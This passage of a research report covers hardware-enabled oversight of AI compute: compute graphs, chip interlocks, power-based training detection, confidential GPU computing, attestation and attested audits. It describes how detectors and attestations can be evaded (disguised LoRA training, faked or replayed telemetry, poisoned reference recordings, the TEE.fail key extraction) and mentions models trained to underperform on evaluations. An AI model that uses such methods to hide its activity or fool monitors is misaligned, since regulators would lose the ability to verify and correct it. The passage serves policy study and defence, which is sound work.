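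The log could become very large. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that each chip runs 10 kernels per second and that describing one takes 1 KB, so 100,000 chips would produce 1 GB of logs per second. Ten kernels per second is probably far too low for inference. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so generating 137 tokens per second would take about 11,000 kernels per second even with only one kernel per layer. CUDA graphs could shrink the log, since the hardware could describe a whole series of kernels once and then record each replay.

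A compute graph would make it harder to pass off one large training run as several small ones. In Petrie and Aarne's design, each guarantee processor keeps a list of all the chips whose work could have influenced its own chip's data, with the number of operations each has performed. It sends this list with any data that leaves the chip. The receiver adds any new entries to its own list and keeps the higher number when a chip appears on both lists.

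A list with a separate entry for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The list shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. For a million chips, the list would take up about 30 MB.

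An operator could still bring in the results of an earlier run disguised as outside data. The design therefore either requires an auditor to vouch for large inputs or makes the chips wait, possibly for months, before using them.

Petrie and Aarne hope software could eventually use the graph to answer harder questions, such as whether a job involves reinforcement learning, how long a model's chains of thought are, and whether evaluations ran properly. These questions come closer to oversight of the model itself, but they still concern the procedure. For example, a compute graph could show that a model wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning before it answered, but not whether the reasoning was honest.

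### Traffic between chips

FlexHEG would record what chips do together by putting an interlock on the path through which data and instructions enter and leave each chip. If there is no other path, the interlock can record the traffic without relying on the accelerator's own reports. It can also encrypt outgoing data so that only approved chips can read it, which limits how many chips can work together. Petrie and Aarne compare this to Fixed Set, a mechanism for restricting a training run to a limited group of GPUs, described in a 2024 RAND paper by Kulp and colleagues.

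According to Petrie and Aarne, the most promising place for an outside team to build an interlock is the network interface controller (NIC), which connects the accelerators in a server to the rest of the data centre. But the NIC misses the traffic that accelerators exchange directly over NVLink, mostly within the same server. An H100 can exchange 900 GB/s over NVLink, while the NIC handles up to 100 GB/s between servers. An interlock closer to the chip could cover the NVLink traffic too, but it would need to encrypt much more data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all NVLink traffic would take computing power equal to about 3% of the H100's own, compared with about 0.5% for traffic over PCIe.

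Network traffic sometimes contains a model's activations. When an operator spreads a model's layers over several servers, each server sends the residual stream to the next. An interlock between two servers would handle one layer's activations for every token. To use them, it would have to match bytes to requests, and it could read activations only at the layers where the model is split. A model that fits in one server normally doesn't send its activations over this network, although a service that runs prefill and decode on separate servers has to send the KV cache between them.

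### Telling training from inference

Many proposed agreements would restrict large training runs but allow inference, so inspectors would need to tell the two apart. Both run a forward pass, but training also runs a backward pass, which computes how each weight should change, and an optimizer update, which changes the weights. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the update was the easiest part to recognize because it produces a brief, deep dip in power. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and trained a classifier on recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work.

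Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe, but the software learned the pattern of the work the operator had declared instead of what training looks like. It raised an alarm when the current differed from that pattern.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine built-in readings from NVIDIA GPUs, including power, temperature, memory use and PCIe traffic. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a meter on the power supply of a whole data centre. At that level, training appears as a regular rise and fall in power about once a second, as the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results.

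| Study | Main result | Hardest disguise | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected | 9 types of GPU |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected; at least 98% with an added rule | One H200 |
| Kimpson | At least 99.9% of training windows detected, including disguised ones | Included in the main result | One H200, with a model of 168 million weights |
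| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% of undisguised training runs detected | 27% of five-minute observations detected; 87% of runs over a day | Simulated power data |

Diluted LoRA was the hardest disguise for both classifiers to detect. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, so its optimizer updates are short, and the operator hides them between long stretches of inference. Gargiulo and Kulp's added rule checks for the dip in power during an update. The four disguises they tested also cut training speed by 28% to 69% compared with ordinary training of the whole model.

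Hiding training from a data centre's power meter could take even more extra computing. Kimpson and colleagues found that only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step evaded their detector. In small-scale training, that much variation meant using 93–267% more computing to reach the same result. But other equipment with a regular cycle can also trigger the detector, and the power data came from a model of a data centre rather than a real one.

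Even an accurate classifier could produce many false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of windows in which no training took place. At that rate, a monitor would raise about 3,000 false alarms each time it checked 100,000 chips doing other work. Regulators would probably need repeated readings, or evidence from another source, before they acted on an alarm.

These results also depend on the readings being genuine. The monitor receives the GPU's counter readings through software that the operator controls, so the operator could fake them or replay old ones from permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari assume that future hardware will sign the readings and protect them from tampering. An external probe avoids the operator's software, but inspectors need physical access to install it. According to Gargiulo and Kulp, they would probably also need to monitor the site continuously.

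Kimpson's method has a different weakness because the inspector first has to record the declared work on the operator's own chips. Kimpson tested the effect of the operator secretly running some training during that recording. The alarm threshold came from 340 five-second windows, and adding 18 windows (90 seconds) of training completely hid one kind of disguised training. Routine checks didn't expose the problem, because the monitor still raised no alarms on permitted work and still caught more than 99% of ordinary training when tested with a known example.

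These schemes could flag oversight workloads. Training an SAE is training, so a good detector should flag it. Replays consist of prefill, and Kimpson's monitor flagged every window of prefill when its reference recordings contained no prefill. A company that began replaying conversations might therefore set off alarms until inspectors made new recordings that included it.

Power measurements also can't prove that oversight took place. Linear probes add so little arithmetic that a power meter would almost certainly miss them. A text monitor running on its own chips would look like any other language model serving users.

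More detailed counters can distinguish different kinds of inference, but reading them is slow. Rahman and Tajdari report that a system called WAVE did this with 87–93% accuracy, using a profiling tool that made programs take 13 to 54 times as long. Physical signals can also reveal content, though most of this research comes from people studying attacks. Gargiulo and Kulp cite work that recovered the architecture and weights of neural networks from such signals, and other work that reconstructed users' text from the experts that a mixture-of-experts model selected. A probe that inspectors install to protect privacy could therefore reveal more than they intended if its readings are very detailed.

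### Licences and protection against tampering

Hardware can also stop working if its owner breaks the rules. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the US think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes combining reports from the chip with operating licences. A security module on each data-centre AI chip would check that the chip has up-to-date firmware and, where required, a current licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. If either check failed, the module would block the chip from operating. To report on the chip's use, the user would make a claim, such as how much computing a training run used, and an isolated part of the processor would provide evidence for it without revealing sensitive data.

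*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists a similar licensing system as one option. A licence contains no information about what a model is doing, but a regulator could require evidence from another source before renewing it. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring proof that the chip's recent work followed the rules.

CNAS points out that companies already use many of the necessary parts. For example, iPhones use on-chip mechanisms to block unauthorized apps, and Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. But commercial versions usually aren't designed to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip. In one attack, the attacker replaces the firmware and then disturbs the chip's voltage just as it checks the firmware's signature, which can make an unprotected chip accept the replacement.

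FlexHEG's enclosure is meant to prevent such attacks, or at least leave evidence of them. Petrie and Aarne describe a mesh of fine conductors around the chip whose electrical properties change if someone cuts through it. A tamper-evident enclosure would let inspectors discover the damage later, which may be enough for checking past use. To enforce rules on future use, the enclosure would also have to disable the chip permanently, for example with a voltage surge.

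Cooling makes tamper-resistant enclosures difficult to build, because a single B200 GPU can give off 1,200 watts of heat and the enclosure has to let that heat out without letting tools in. Companies already sell sealed devices for protecting cryptographic keys, but Petrie and Aarne found only four with the highest rating under the US standard. They think state-backed attackers could probably defeat even the best current enclosures.

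Parts of these proposals are at very different stages of development. External power measurement works on real GPUs, at least for the workloads that Gargiulo, Kulp and Kimpson tested. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that measures power at high resolution. In April 2025, the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were developing signed records of how a model was trained, using security features already built into processors. The NIC interlock, the automated compute graph and a secure enclosure suited to AI accelerators were still development projects in the flexHEG roadmap.

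### Where hardware records meet interpretability

Hardware could prove a model's test results to a regulator without revealing the weights. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests running evaluations on the sealed device, which would then sign the score. The device could also run tests during training and stop the training if the model became too capable.

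A developer could train a model to do badly on purpose, which Petrie and colleagues call a very difficult open problem. FlexHEG might be able to verify that no such training took place, but they say this would be hard to do while keeping the training private.

The device could also run a probe or an SAE during the test and sign the readings along with the score. If the readings suggested that the model's activations encoded the right answer when it gave a wrong one, the regulator would have a reason to investigate. The signature would show that the probe ran as described, but the regulator would need separate evidence that the probe can detect deliberate underperformance.

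Hardware records could also help prove that a company ran a monitor, such as an activation probe, on live traffic, but several kinds would be needed. An instruction log could show that the chip ran the probe's program, and a hash of the relevant memory could show that it used the approved weights. Neither would rule out the company giving the probe activations from a harmless conversation instead. A compute graph could rule this out by tracing the probe's input back through the model's layers to the user's actual prompt. LMSM, the serving system that refuses a request when a required capture fails to run, already makes a simpler check in software, but an outside auditor would have to trust that the operator hadn't changed that software.

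Petrie and colleagues propose a related use called controlled deployment. The developer encrypts a model so that only approved devices can decrypt it, and those devices run it only with the required safeguards in place. The same arrangement could in principle prevent the model from running without a monitor.

None of these records would make the monitor more accurate. Even if a sealed chip certified that Google's probe for cyberattack requests had run on every request, the probe would miss just as many attacks disguised as stories. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) proposes using hardware to slow down a dangerous model, but says that classifying the model's behaviour on the chip would depend on advances in interpretability.

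## Cloud privacy, encryption and who can see inside a model

Many AI developers run their models on servers rented from a cloud provider. Businesses use those models over the internet, and an outside auditor may want to check them. What each party can see depends partly on whether the server uses confidential computing, hardware protection that encrypts or isolates data while it is in use to shield it even from the machine's operator.

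| | Ordinary rented server | With confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Chip hours, network traffic and power use; could also read memory | Chip hours, amount of network traffic, power use and basic GPU health |
| Model developer | Weights, prompts, answers and activations | The same, unless the developer designs the service to lock itself out |
| Business customer | Its own prompts and answers | The same, plus evidence of which software is running |
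| Outside auditor | Whatever the developer agrees to show | The same, plus test results signed inside the protected system |

Cloud providers already keep enough records to be useful to regulators. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued that providers could keep records on customers, verify their activities and help enforce the rules. They thought a provider could estimate how much computing a job used, and whether it was training or inference, mostly from information it already has. Billing records alone are enough to calculate the most computing a customer could have used. For example, 10,000 H100s rented for 90 days can perform at most about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly twice what it took to train Llama 405B.

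None of this shows the provider what a model is computing. Petrie and Aarne think cloud providers could verify how customers use their chips under a country's own laws, but that rival countries may not find a provider they all trust. Google also runs its own models in its own data centres, where it would be checking itself.

### How a GPU runs a job in confidential mode

Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or on a network, but a program has to decrypt the data to use it. On an ordinary server, whoever controls the machine can then read it from memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain how NVIDIA's GPUs close this gap. A job runs roughly as follows:

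1. During manufacture, NVIDIA builds a private signing key into each GPU. No software can read it.
2. The server's main processor starts a confidential virtual machine, which is an isolated computer inside the server. The processor protects its memory from the cloud provider's own software.
3. The GPU starts with firmware that NVIDIA has signed, then agrees on a secret key with its driver inside the virtual machine.
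4. The GPU and the processor each produce an attestation, a signed statement of what they are running. A verification service compares these statements with approved versions.
5. If they match, the developer sends the virtual machine the key that decrypts the model's weights.
6. To send data to the GPU, the driver encrypts it and puts it in a shared area of memory, known as a bounce buffer. The GPU copies the data, decrypts it and checks that nobody has altered it. Results go back the same way.
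7. When the job ends, the system clears the GPU and destroys the keys.

In confidential mode, the GPU still computes on unencrypted numbers, so most of the slowdown comes from starting programs and moving data. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports that a Qwen model with 397 billion weights lost 1.0–7.5% of its throughput on Blackwell Ultra GPUs. This is the manufacturer's own test, but it suggests that speed is no longer much of a reason to leave confidential mode off.

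The protection also covers larger systems now. On Hopper servers, the eight-GPU mode leaves traffic between the GPUs unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts that traffic, and NVIDIA's Vera Rubin extends confidential computing to a whole rack of 72 GPUs.

### What confidential mode blocks

Software inside the virtual machine can still read activations. A developer who runs probes in an inference engine can keep running them in confidential mode, because the probes are part of the protected job. Observers outside the virtual machine lose access, and many proposals for hardware-based governance would put the inspector there.

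For example, Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that NVIDIA turns off performance counters in full confidential mode because an attacker could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. A developer mode keeps the encryption but turns the counters back on. However, a GPU in this mode fails attestation, according to release notes from NVIDIA (2025). An operator therefore can't profile a GPU this way while proving that it is fully protected. NVIDIA's main profiler for individual GPU programs, Nsight Compute, doesn't support any confidential mode, according to NVIDIA's *Known Issues*.

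The cloud provider also loses some of the readings it normally gets from the server's management controller, a small separate computer that technicians use for maintenance. In confidential mode, the controller receives only anonymous information about the GPU's health. Rahman and Tajdari's training detector, which relies on the GPU's built-in readings, would probably have to run inside the virtual machine, where the developer would control it. A current probe clamped around the power cables would still work.

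Reading the GPU's memory from a separate device is even harder. GPUDirect RDMA normally lets another device, such as a network card, read GPU memory directly. Petrie and Aarne suggested in April 2025 that flexHEG's guarantee processor might read high-bandwidth memory this way, but noted that confidential computing blocked it. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes still listed GPUDirect RDMA as incompatible with confidential computing, separately from the features that a later release might enable. NVIDIA's operations guide from that autumn (NVIDIA, 2025) also lists it as unsupported.

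NVIDIA may have its own reasons to change this. Petrie and Aarne point out that efficient confidential computing across several servers might need the same kind of access. Blackwell also supports TDISP, a standard that lets a virtual machine communicate securely with a PCIe device once it has established trust in the device. In principle a guarantee processor could connect the same way, but the developer controls the virtual machine and would have to allow the connection.

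Confidential mode also makes it harder to export activations to the host. NVIDIA says that many copies between the GPU and the host effectively become synchronous, so the program waits for each to finish. The encrypted connection may also be slower. The capture library DMI-Lib relies on background copies and direct writes to host memory, so it would probably need changes to work well in confidential mode. Nobody seems to have published a test of this.

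A probe that runs on the GPU and exports only its score avoids most of this. The main remaining problem is that confidential mode makes each GPU program slower to start, which matters most for small programs such as probes. Recording the probe in the same CUDA graph as the model should help.

### Services that don't keep conversations

Some AI services, such as Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Google's Private AI Compute, process requests from phones and other devices on servers designed to prevent even the company's own staff from reading the requests. A monitor can still run on such a server, because the software has to read a request to answer it. But if the monitor raises an alarm, the company can't open the conversation to check whether the alarm was right.

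Business customers often get a similar promise by contract. Under zero data retention, the developer deletes prompts and answers once it has processed a request, as OpenAI explains in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Live probes and text monitors can still check each request, but some attacks are spread over many conversations, and a monitor that checks each conversation separately may miss them. The developer also can't replay old conversations when it discovers a new kind of misuse.

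In June 2026, Anthropic decided that this risk was too great for its most capable models. It began requiring businesses to let it keep conversations with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, even if they used the models through Amazon's or Google's cloud. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* that Anthropic expected the policy to be unpopular and saw real risks to its business, especially if competitors didn't follow.

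OpenAI didn't follow, and in August it announced Private Safety Processing, which uses automated software to look for patterns across related conversations. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) outlines how it works. The conversations stay on the customer's own servers, or OpenAI stores them encrypted with a key the customer controls. The software sends OpenAI a narrow signal about the type of activity it has found, and the customer investigates. OpenAI began rolling the system out on 22 September, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*.

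Anthropic soon dropped the data retention requirement, a change that CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributes to pressure from business customers. In November, Anthropic opened a public beta of its replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Pogorelec (2026) describes in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*. Under this programme, customers who don't want Anthropic to keep their data have to store it themselves or with certain cloud providers.

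Both systems can leave a transcript that someone could replay later, but the developer needs the customer's help to read it. This should work well if the customer wants to find a dishonest employee or a stolen account. It's much weaker if the customer is the attacker, who could ignore the alert or delete the conversations. A developer could make tampering easier to detect by keeping a hash of each conversation, although a hash can't bring back a deleted transcript.

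Outsiders also can't yet tell how well either system protects privacy or detects misuse, because both companies have published few technical details. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted by CBINEWS, thinks OpenAI's design is feasible but difficult to verify. He points out that no system can detect behaviour over time without storing some information. Even under zero retention, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers. CX Today suggests that buyers ask whether a provider retains such signals, where it stores them and who controls the encryption keys.

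Customers have good reason to worry about stored data. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) describes an experiment in which the security company Dragos sent AI services nearly 2 million prompts containing bait. Dragos found that three providers had suffered breaches, and someone tested stolen Amazon cloud keys within hours. McDaniel concludes that zero retention is a promise rather than a technical control. His employer, GitGuardian, benefits from that conclusion because it sells tools that keep secrets out of prompts, but the breaches matter regardless of who reported them.

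### Proving that a monitor ran

Confidential computing could replace part of that promise with evidence. If a developer puts its inference engine and probes in the same virtual-machine image, the hardware can sign a hash of the image, which anyone can compare with the hash of an approved version. A customer could check that the software has no function for saving prompts, and a regulator could check that it includes a particular monitor, both without seeing any conversations.

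Someone still has to read the code to confirm that the approved version does what the developer claims. Publishing everything would make this easiest, but attackers could use a published probe to practise getting past it. The developer could instead show the probe to a trusted auditor and publish only its hash.

Attestation usually happens once, when the system starts, and shows only which software the server loaded. That software then has to make sure that the monitor checks every request, as LMSM already does. If LMSM were part of the attested image, the operator couldn't remove the check without changing the image's hash.

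An operator with physical access to the server could still fake the evidence. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University demonstrated this in 2025 with the TEE.fail attack. Intel (2025) explains that the attacker places a device on the connection between the processor and its memory and records the encrypted data. Some values repeat often and look the same each time they are encrypted, so the attacker can build a dictionary that translates them back. The researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines. They then ran GPU jobs outside the protected environment while passing NVIDIA's attestation.

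Intel treats such attacks as out of scope, and Nertney and Mandakolathur also exclude sophisticated physical attacks. That is reasonable for a product that protects customers from hackers and from a cloud provider's software. The exclusion is a much bigger problem for oversight, because the company under inspection may own the server. Attestations from a rented server are probably more convincing, since the developer can't open the machine and the cloud provider has less reason to help the developer cheat. Where developers own their data centres, regulators would need physical inspections or a tamper-resistant enclosure like flexHEG's.

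### Testing a model without seeing its weights

Developers often want to protect their models' weights from auditors, and auditors often want to keep their test questions secret so that developers can't train the models on them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting the model and the test together in a protected environment that neither side can look into.

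Their design has three steps:

1. **Preparation (optional).** The developer sends the encrypted model to the protected environment, which makes a smaller version with lower-precision weights. The hardware signs a statement linking the hashes of the two versions.
2. **Audit.** The developer uploads the encrypted model and the auditor uploads the encrypted test. The environment runs the test and publishes one overall score, signed together with the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions.
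3. **Use.** When someone later uses the model, the environment checks that its hash matches the audited one. It signs each answer together with the prompt, the model's hash and the audit score. A user who gets a harmful answer can show it to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on CPUs rather than GPUs. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarization and toxic conversations. The enclave had too little memory for the full model, so they reduced its weights to 4-bit precision.

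| | Enclave, 4-bit model | Processor without enclave, 4-bit model | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| General-knowledge accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave roughly doubled the price, and using a CPU instead of a GPU raised it much more. The paper puts the total at 21.7 times the price of GPU inference, but its figures show that this ratio excludes the enclave. With the enclave, the ratio is about 48. At 1.84 tokens per second, a test that generates a million tokens would take more than six days.

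Newer hardware should remove most of this overhead. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on confidential GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU inference, and NVIDIA's later measurements suggest the difference could be much smaller. Schnabl and colleagues also listed the lack of multi-GPU support as a limit on model size, but Blackwell has since relaxed that limit, so an auditor could test the full model. In the prototype, the 4-bit version was 7.5 percentage points less accurate than the full one, though they attribute part of the gap to a shorter context. A score for one version may therefore be a poor guide to how the other would perform.

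Everyone involved has to trust the maker of the security hardware, which is Amazon for the prototype. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers so each party can choose which result to believe. This makes a false result less likely to go unnoticed, but it also makes the weights and questions easier to steal, because an attacker needs to break only one of the systems.

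As on flexHEG's sealed device, the audit code could run a probe or an SAE instead of a benchmark. This would suit a fixed test, such as checking whether a known deception probe fires more often than it did on the previous version. Exploratory research is harder to do this way because researchers usually look at activations from one experiment before designing the next, and the more detail they see, the more they could learn about the weights.

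### Shared facilities for outside researchers

Researchers without their own large GPUs can do this kind of exploratory work at shared facilities. In the United States, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) keeps open models loaded on its servers and lets several research groups use them at once. A researcher writes an experiment with NNsight on an ordinary computer and sends it to the server, which runs it inside the model and returns the results.

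*eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) tested a European version at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany, giving 16 researchers chosen from 29 applicants free access for about six weeks. The server had eight NVIDIA A6000 GPUs with 48 GB of memory each. It ran GPT-2 and two versions of DeepSeek-R1, one with 8 billion weights and one with 70 billion, which took up five GPUs. Researchers used the two smaller models most. They changed activations to see how the answers changed, trained linear probes and studied SAE features.

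The server handled more than 700 requests on its busiest day. About half of the users who gave feedback estimated that it saved them 10–30% of their time, and another third estimated 30–50%, though Heithoff and colleagues note that relatively few responded. Models sometimes froze, and some crashed when split over several GPUs. Downloading activations could take up to 30 minutes. The 70-billion-weight model produces about 1.3 MB of residual stream per token, so the activations for 100,000 tokens would take about 17 minutes to download over a one-gigabit connection. Users asked to run several steps on the server, such as selecting the strongest features and then applying a probe, so that they could download only the final result.

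More GPUs and faster connections would solve many of these problems, but they wouldn't give researchers access to the most capable models, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't let outsiders read activations through their public services. A developer could offer an NDIF-style service for its own models, but it would have to stop users from extracting the weights. To do so, it could run approved experiments in a protected environment and limit how much data leaves, as Attestable Audits does. The main obstacle is that developers have little incentive to offer this access.

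### Activation logs as personal data

Shared facilities mostly run models on text that researchers choose, but a company that records activations from live traffic is storing information about its users. In a model like Llama, the residual stream for each token starts as a vector from a fixed table, so anyone with that table and a log of the starting vectors can look up the words.

A company can't treat an activation log as anonymous just because it contains no text, even if the log also leaves out the starting vectors. Someone with the model's weights could compute the activations for each possible first token until one matched the log, then do the same for the second token, and so on. Llama 405B has about 128,000 possible tokens, so recovering a 4,096-token conversation this way would take three Rubin chips at most about ten hours at peak speed, ignoring attention scores. A better search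 would probably be much faster.

Activations are also harder to redact than transcripts. Deleting a name from a transcript doesn't remove it from the activations, because the attention step has already mixed information about that name into the vectors of later tokens. A probe may also be able to read the model's guess about the user's age or health from an activation log, even if the user never mentioned either. Heithoff and colleagues plan to make eDIF's data handling comply with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. A commercial service would have much more sensitive data to protect.

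Privacy is a strong objection to storing full activations from users' conversations. A saved transcript that investigators can replay is easier to redact, encrypt or delete than activations. The objection is weaker against a probe that reads activations on the GPU, discards them at once and keeps only a score, because an attacker would have far less to steal. The score can still be sensitive, for example if it shows that a user was probably asking about self-harm, so the company needs rules on who can see it and for how long.

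## How markets, export rules and lead times shape chip design

Chipmakers design for their customers, and oversight is a small part of what those customers buy chips for. If oversight needs much the same from a chip as ordinary AI work does, chips may come to suit it without any rule requiring that.

### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued that a research idea often succeeds because it suits the hardware and software of its day, not because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker's main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the basic ideas by the 1980s, but ordinary processors ran them slowly. Progress sped up once researchers tried GPUs, which companies had built for video games. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could pick out cats, and a year later another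 team did it with two cores and four GPUs. Hardware held back capsule networks, a more recent kind of image model, because accelerators ran their main operations badly.

Most oversight methods are on the lucky side. Probes, SAEs, text monitors and replays all rely on the same kinds of arithmetic as ordinary model serving. A chip that gets better at serving models therefore tends to get better at overseeing them too. There are exceptions, such as the attention scores that fused kernels throw away, but better software has dealt with much of that problem.

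This test is biased, though, because it covers only methods that survived. Interpretability researchers had GPUs, so they developed methods that GPUs run well. They may have dropped or never tried a method that had to follow millions of irregular paths through a network. Today's chips don't seem to limit today's methods, but nobody knows which methods researchers would have developed with different chips.

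### Commercial reasons to read activations

Several groups of paying customers also want access to activations. The clearest case is customers who use speculative decoding, which relies on small draft models. EAGLE-3, a popular draft-model design from 2025, reads the main model's activations at three depths. On a model the size of Llama 405B, those activations would total about 98 KB per token, or 2.4% of the full residual stream.

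Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. Usually the small model copies only the output probabilities, but some versions also match the large model's activations, which developers must then capture for a lot of text. Engineers also compare activations layer by layer when they move a model to a new chip or number format and its outputs are wrong. Companies that train models with reinforcement learning want the training software to reproduce what the inference server computed, which is a large part of why SGLang has deterministic kernels and some training software records expert routes. Auditors who need accurate replays can use the same tools.

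These customers don't need everything that oversight requires. A developer training a draft model can lose a tenth of the activations without much harm, but a safety monitor can't. Debugging usually happens on a test server, where speed matters little. None of these customers has to prove to an outsider that the capture ran. Commercial demand will probably keep making activations easier to capture, but it gives vendors much less reason to supply such proof.

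### Where inference hardware is heading

Memory is the scarcest resource for large monitors, and high-bandwidth memory has been getting more expensive. Ma and Patterson report that its price per gigabyte rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025, because taller stacks are harder to make. The price of ordinary DDR4 memory fell by 46% between 2022 and 2025. Ma and Patterson propose four changes to inference hardware to serve users at lower cost, but these changes would also affect monitors.

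High-bandwidth flash, which stacks flash memory the way HBM stacks ordinary memory, is the most useful option for oversight. Ma and Patterson give rough figures of 512 GB per stack, compared with 48 GB for an HBM4 stack with the same read speed of 1.6 TB/s. Flash wears out when software rewrites it often, so it suits data that rarely changes, such as the weights of a running model or monitor. One flash stack could hold the weights of 32 text monitors with 8 billion weights each.

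Flash could also hold very large SAEs. Million-feature encoders for every layer of Llama 405B take up 4.1 TB, which would fill about 86 HBM4 stacks but only eight flash stacks. Reading them once from eight flash stacks would take about 0.3 seconds. That is far too slow for each step of a live conversation but acceptable in a replay, where one read can serve thousands of tokens. Flash would remove the memory obstacle but not the computing one, since the encoders would still need five times the model's own arithmetic.

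Flash would be a bad place to keep captured activations. Exporting Llama 405B's full residual stream on a busy server would produce 14 GB/s per chip, enough to overwrite a 512 GB flash stack about 2,400 times a day.

Ma and Patterson also recommend putting processors near the memory, on separate dies, rather than inside the memory dies, where software has to cut a model into pieces of 32 to 64 MB. A million-feature SAE for one layer would need more than 500 such pieces, but only two or three of the 16 to 32 GB pieces that near-memory processors allow. Memory bandwidth limits how fast an SAE can run during decode, so the extra bandwidth from near-memory processing should help. Linear probes need so little bandwidth that they would hardly benefit.

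Another of the four changes, shortening delays between chips, could make oversight harder. One option is to store small incoming messages in on-chip memory instead of HBM. The chip's software could still copy the activations out, but a separate device that reads HBM would miss them. Ma and Patterson also suggest that, if answers stay good enough, a chip could stop waiting for a late message and substitute an old result or fake data. An auditor could not replay such a run exactly without a log of every substitution. The log would be small, but designers would have to plan for it.

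### Chips that favour interpretable models

Hooker's argument may apply to the models as well as to the methods for studying them. *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) argues that GPUs helped opaque models become dominant. A chip's power use rises with at least the cube of its clock speed, so designers eventually had to add parallel units instead of making each one faster. Parallel chips suited large, densely connected networks much better than decision trees, whose steps people can follow. Dense networks also tend to represent more features than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. Each neuron then helps represent many unrelated concepts, so researchers can't assign it a single clear function.

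Seet and colleagues contrast this with a generalised additive model, which handles each input separately:

y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

Anyone can see how much each input contributed to the answer. But many real problems depend on combinations of inputs, and the number of combinations grows very quickly. With 100 inputs there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. A model that uses many of these combinations is more accurate but harder to understand.

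They propose building this trade-off into hardware. Links between the chip's nodes would be slower and carry less data, while each node could compute more complicated functions. Mixing features from distant parts of the model would take longer, so developers would have a reason to keep features apart.

The case rests largely on analogy, and Seet and colleagues expect such hardware to be competitive only on smaller datasets. They cite a training method by Liu and colleagues that penalises connections between distant neurons. The method made networks more modular with little loss of performance, but only on small tasks. It ran without special hardware, which suggests that developers could test the idea in software first. Seet and colleagues accept that brains are hard to interpret despite having local wiring, but they attribute this mostly to the complicated functions that biological neurons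 compute.

Seet and colleagues don't expect companies to switch for interpretability alone, and hope lower energy use would persuade them. That looks unlikely for large language models, at least for now. Ma and Patterson want more memory bandwidth and faster links because inference needs them, which is nearly the opposite of what Seet and colleagues propose.

### Chips made to fit export rules

Rules can change chips much faster than research arguments do. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, began requiring licences to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. The main test had two parts. A chip needed a licence if its links to other chips carried at least 600 GB/s and it also reached 4,800 on this score:

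trillions of operations per second × bits per operation.

NVIDIA's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scored 4,992 (312 × 16), and its links carried exactly 600 GB/s. NVIDIA kept the processing speed the same, reduced the link speed to 400 GB/s and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. It modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800.

A year later, BIS dropped the link test. It kept the score, now called total processing performance (TPP), and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The rule covered any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800. It also covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9.

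| Chip | 16-bit arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Links to other accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
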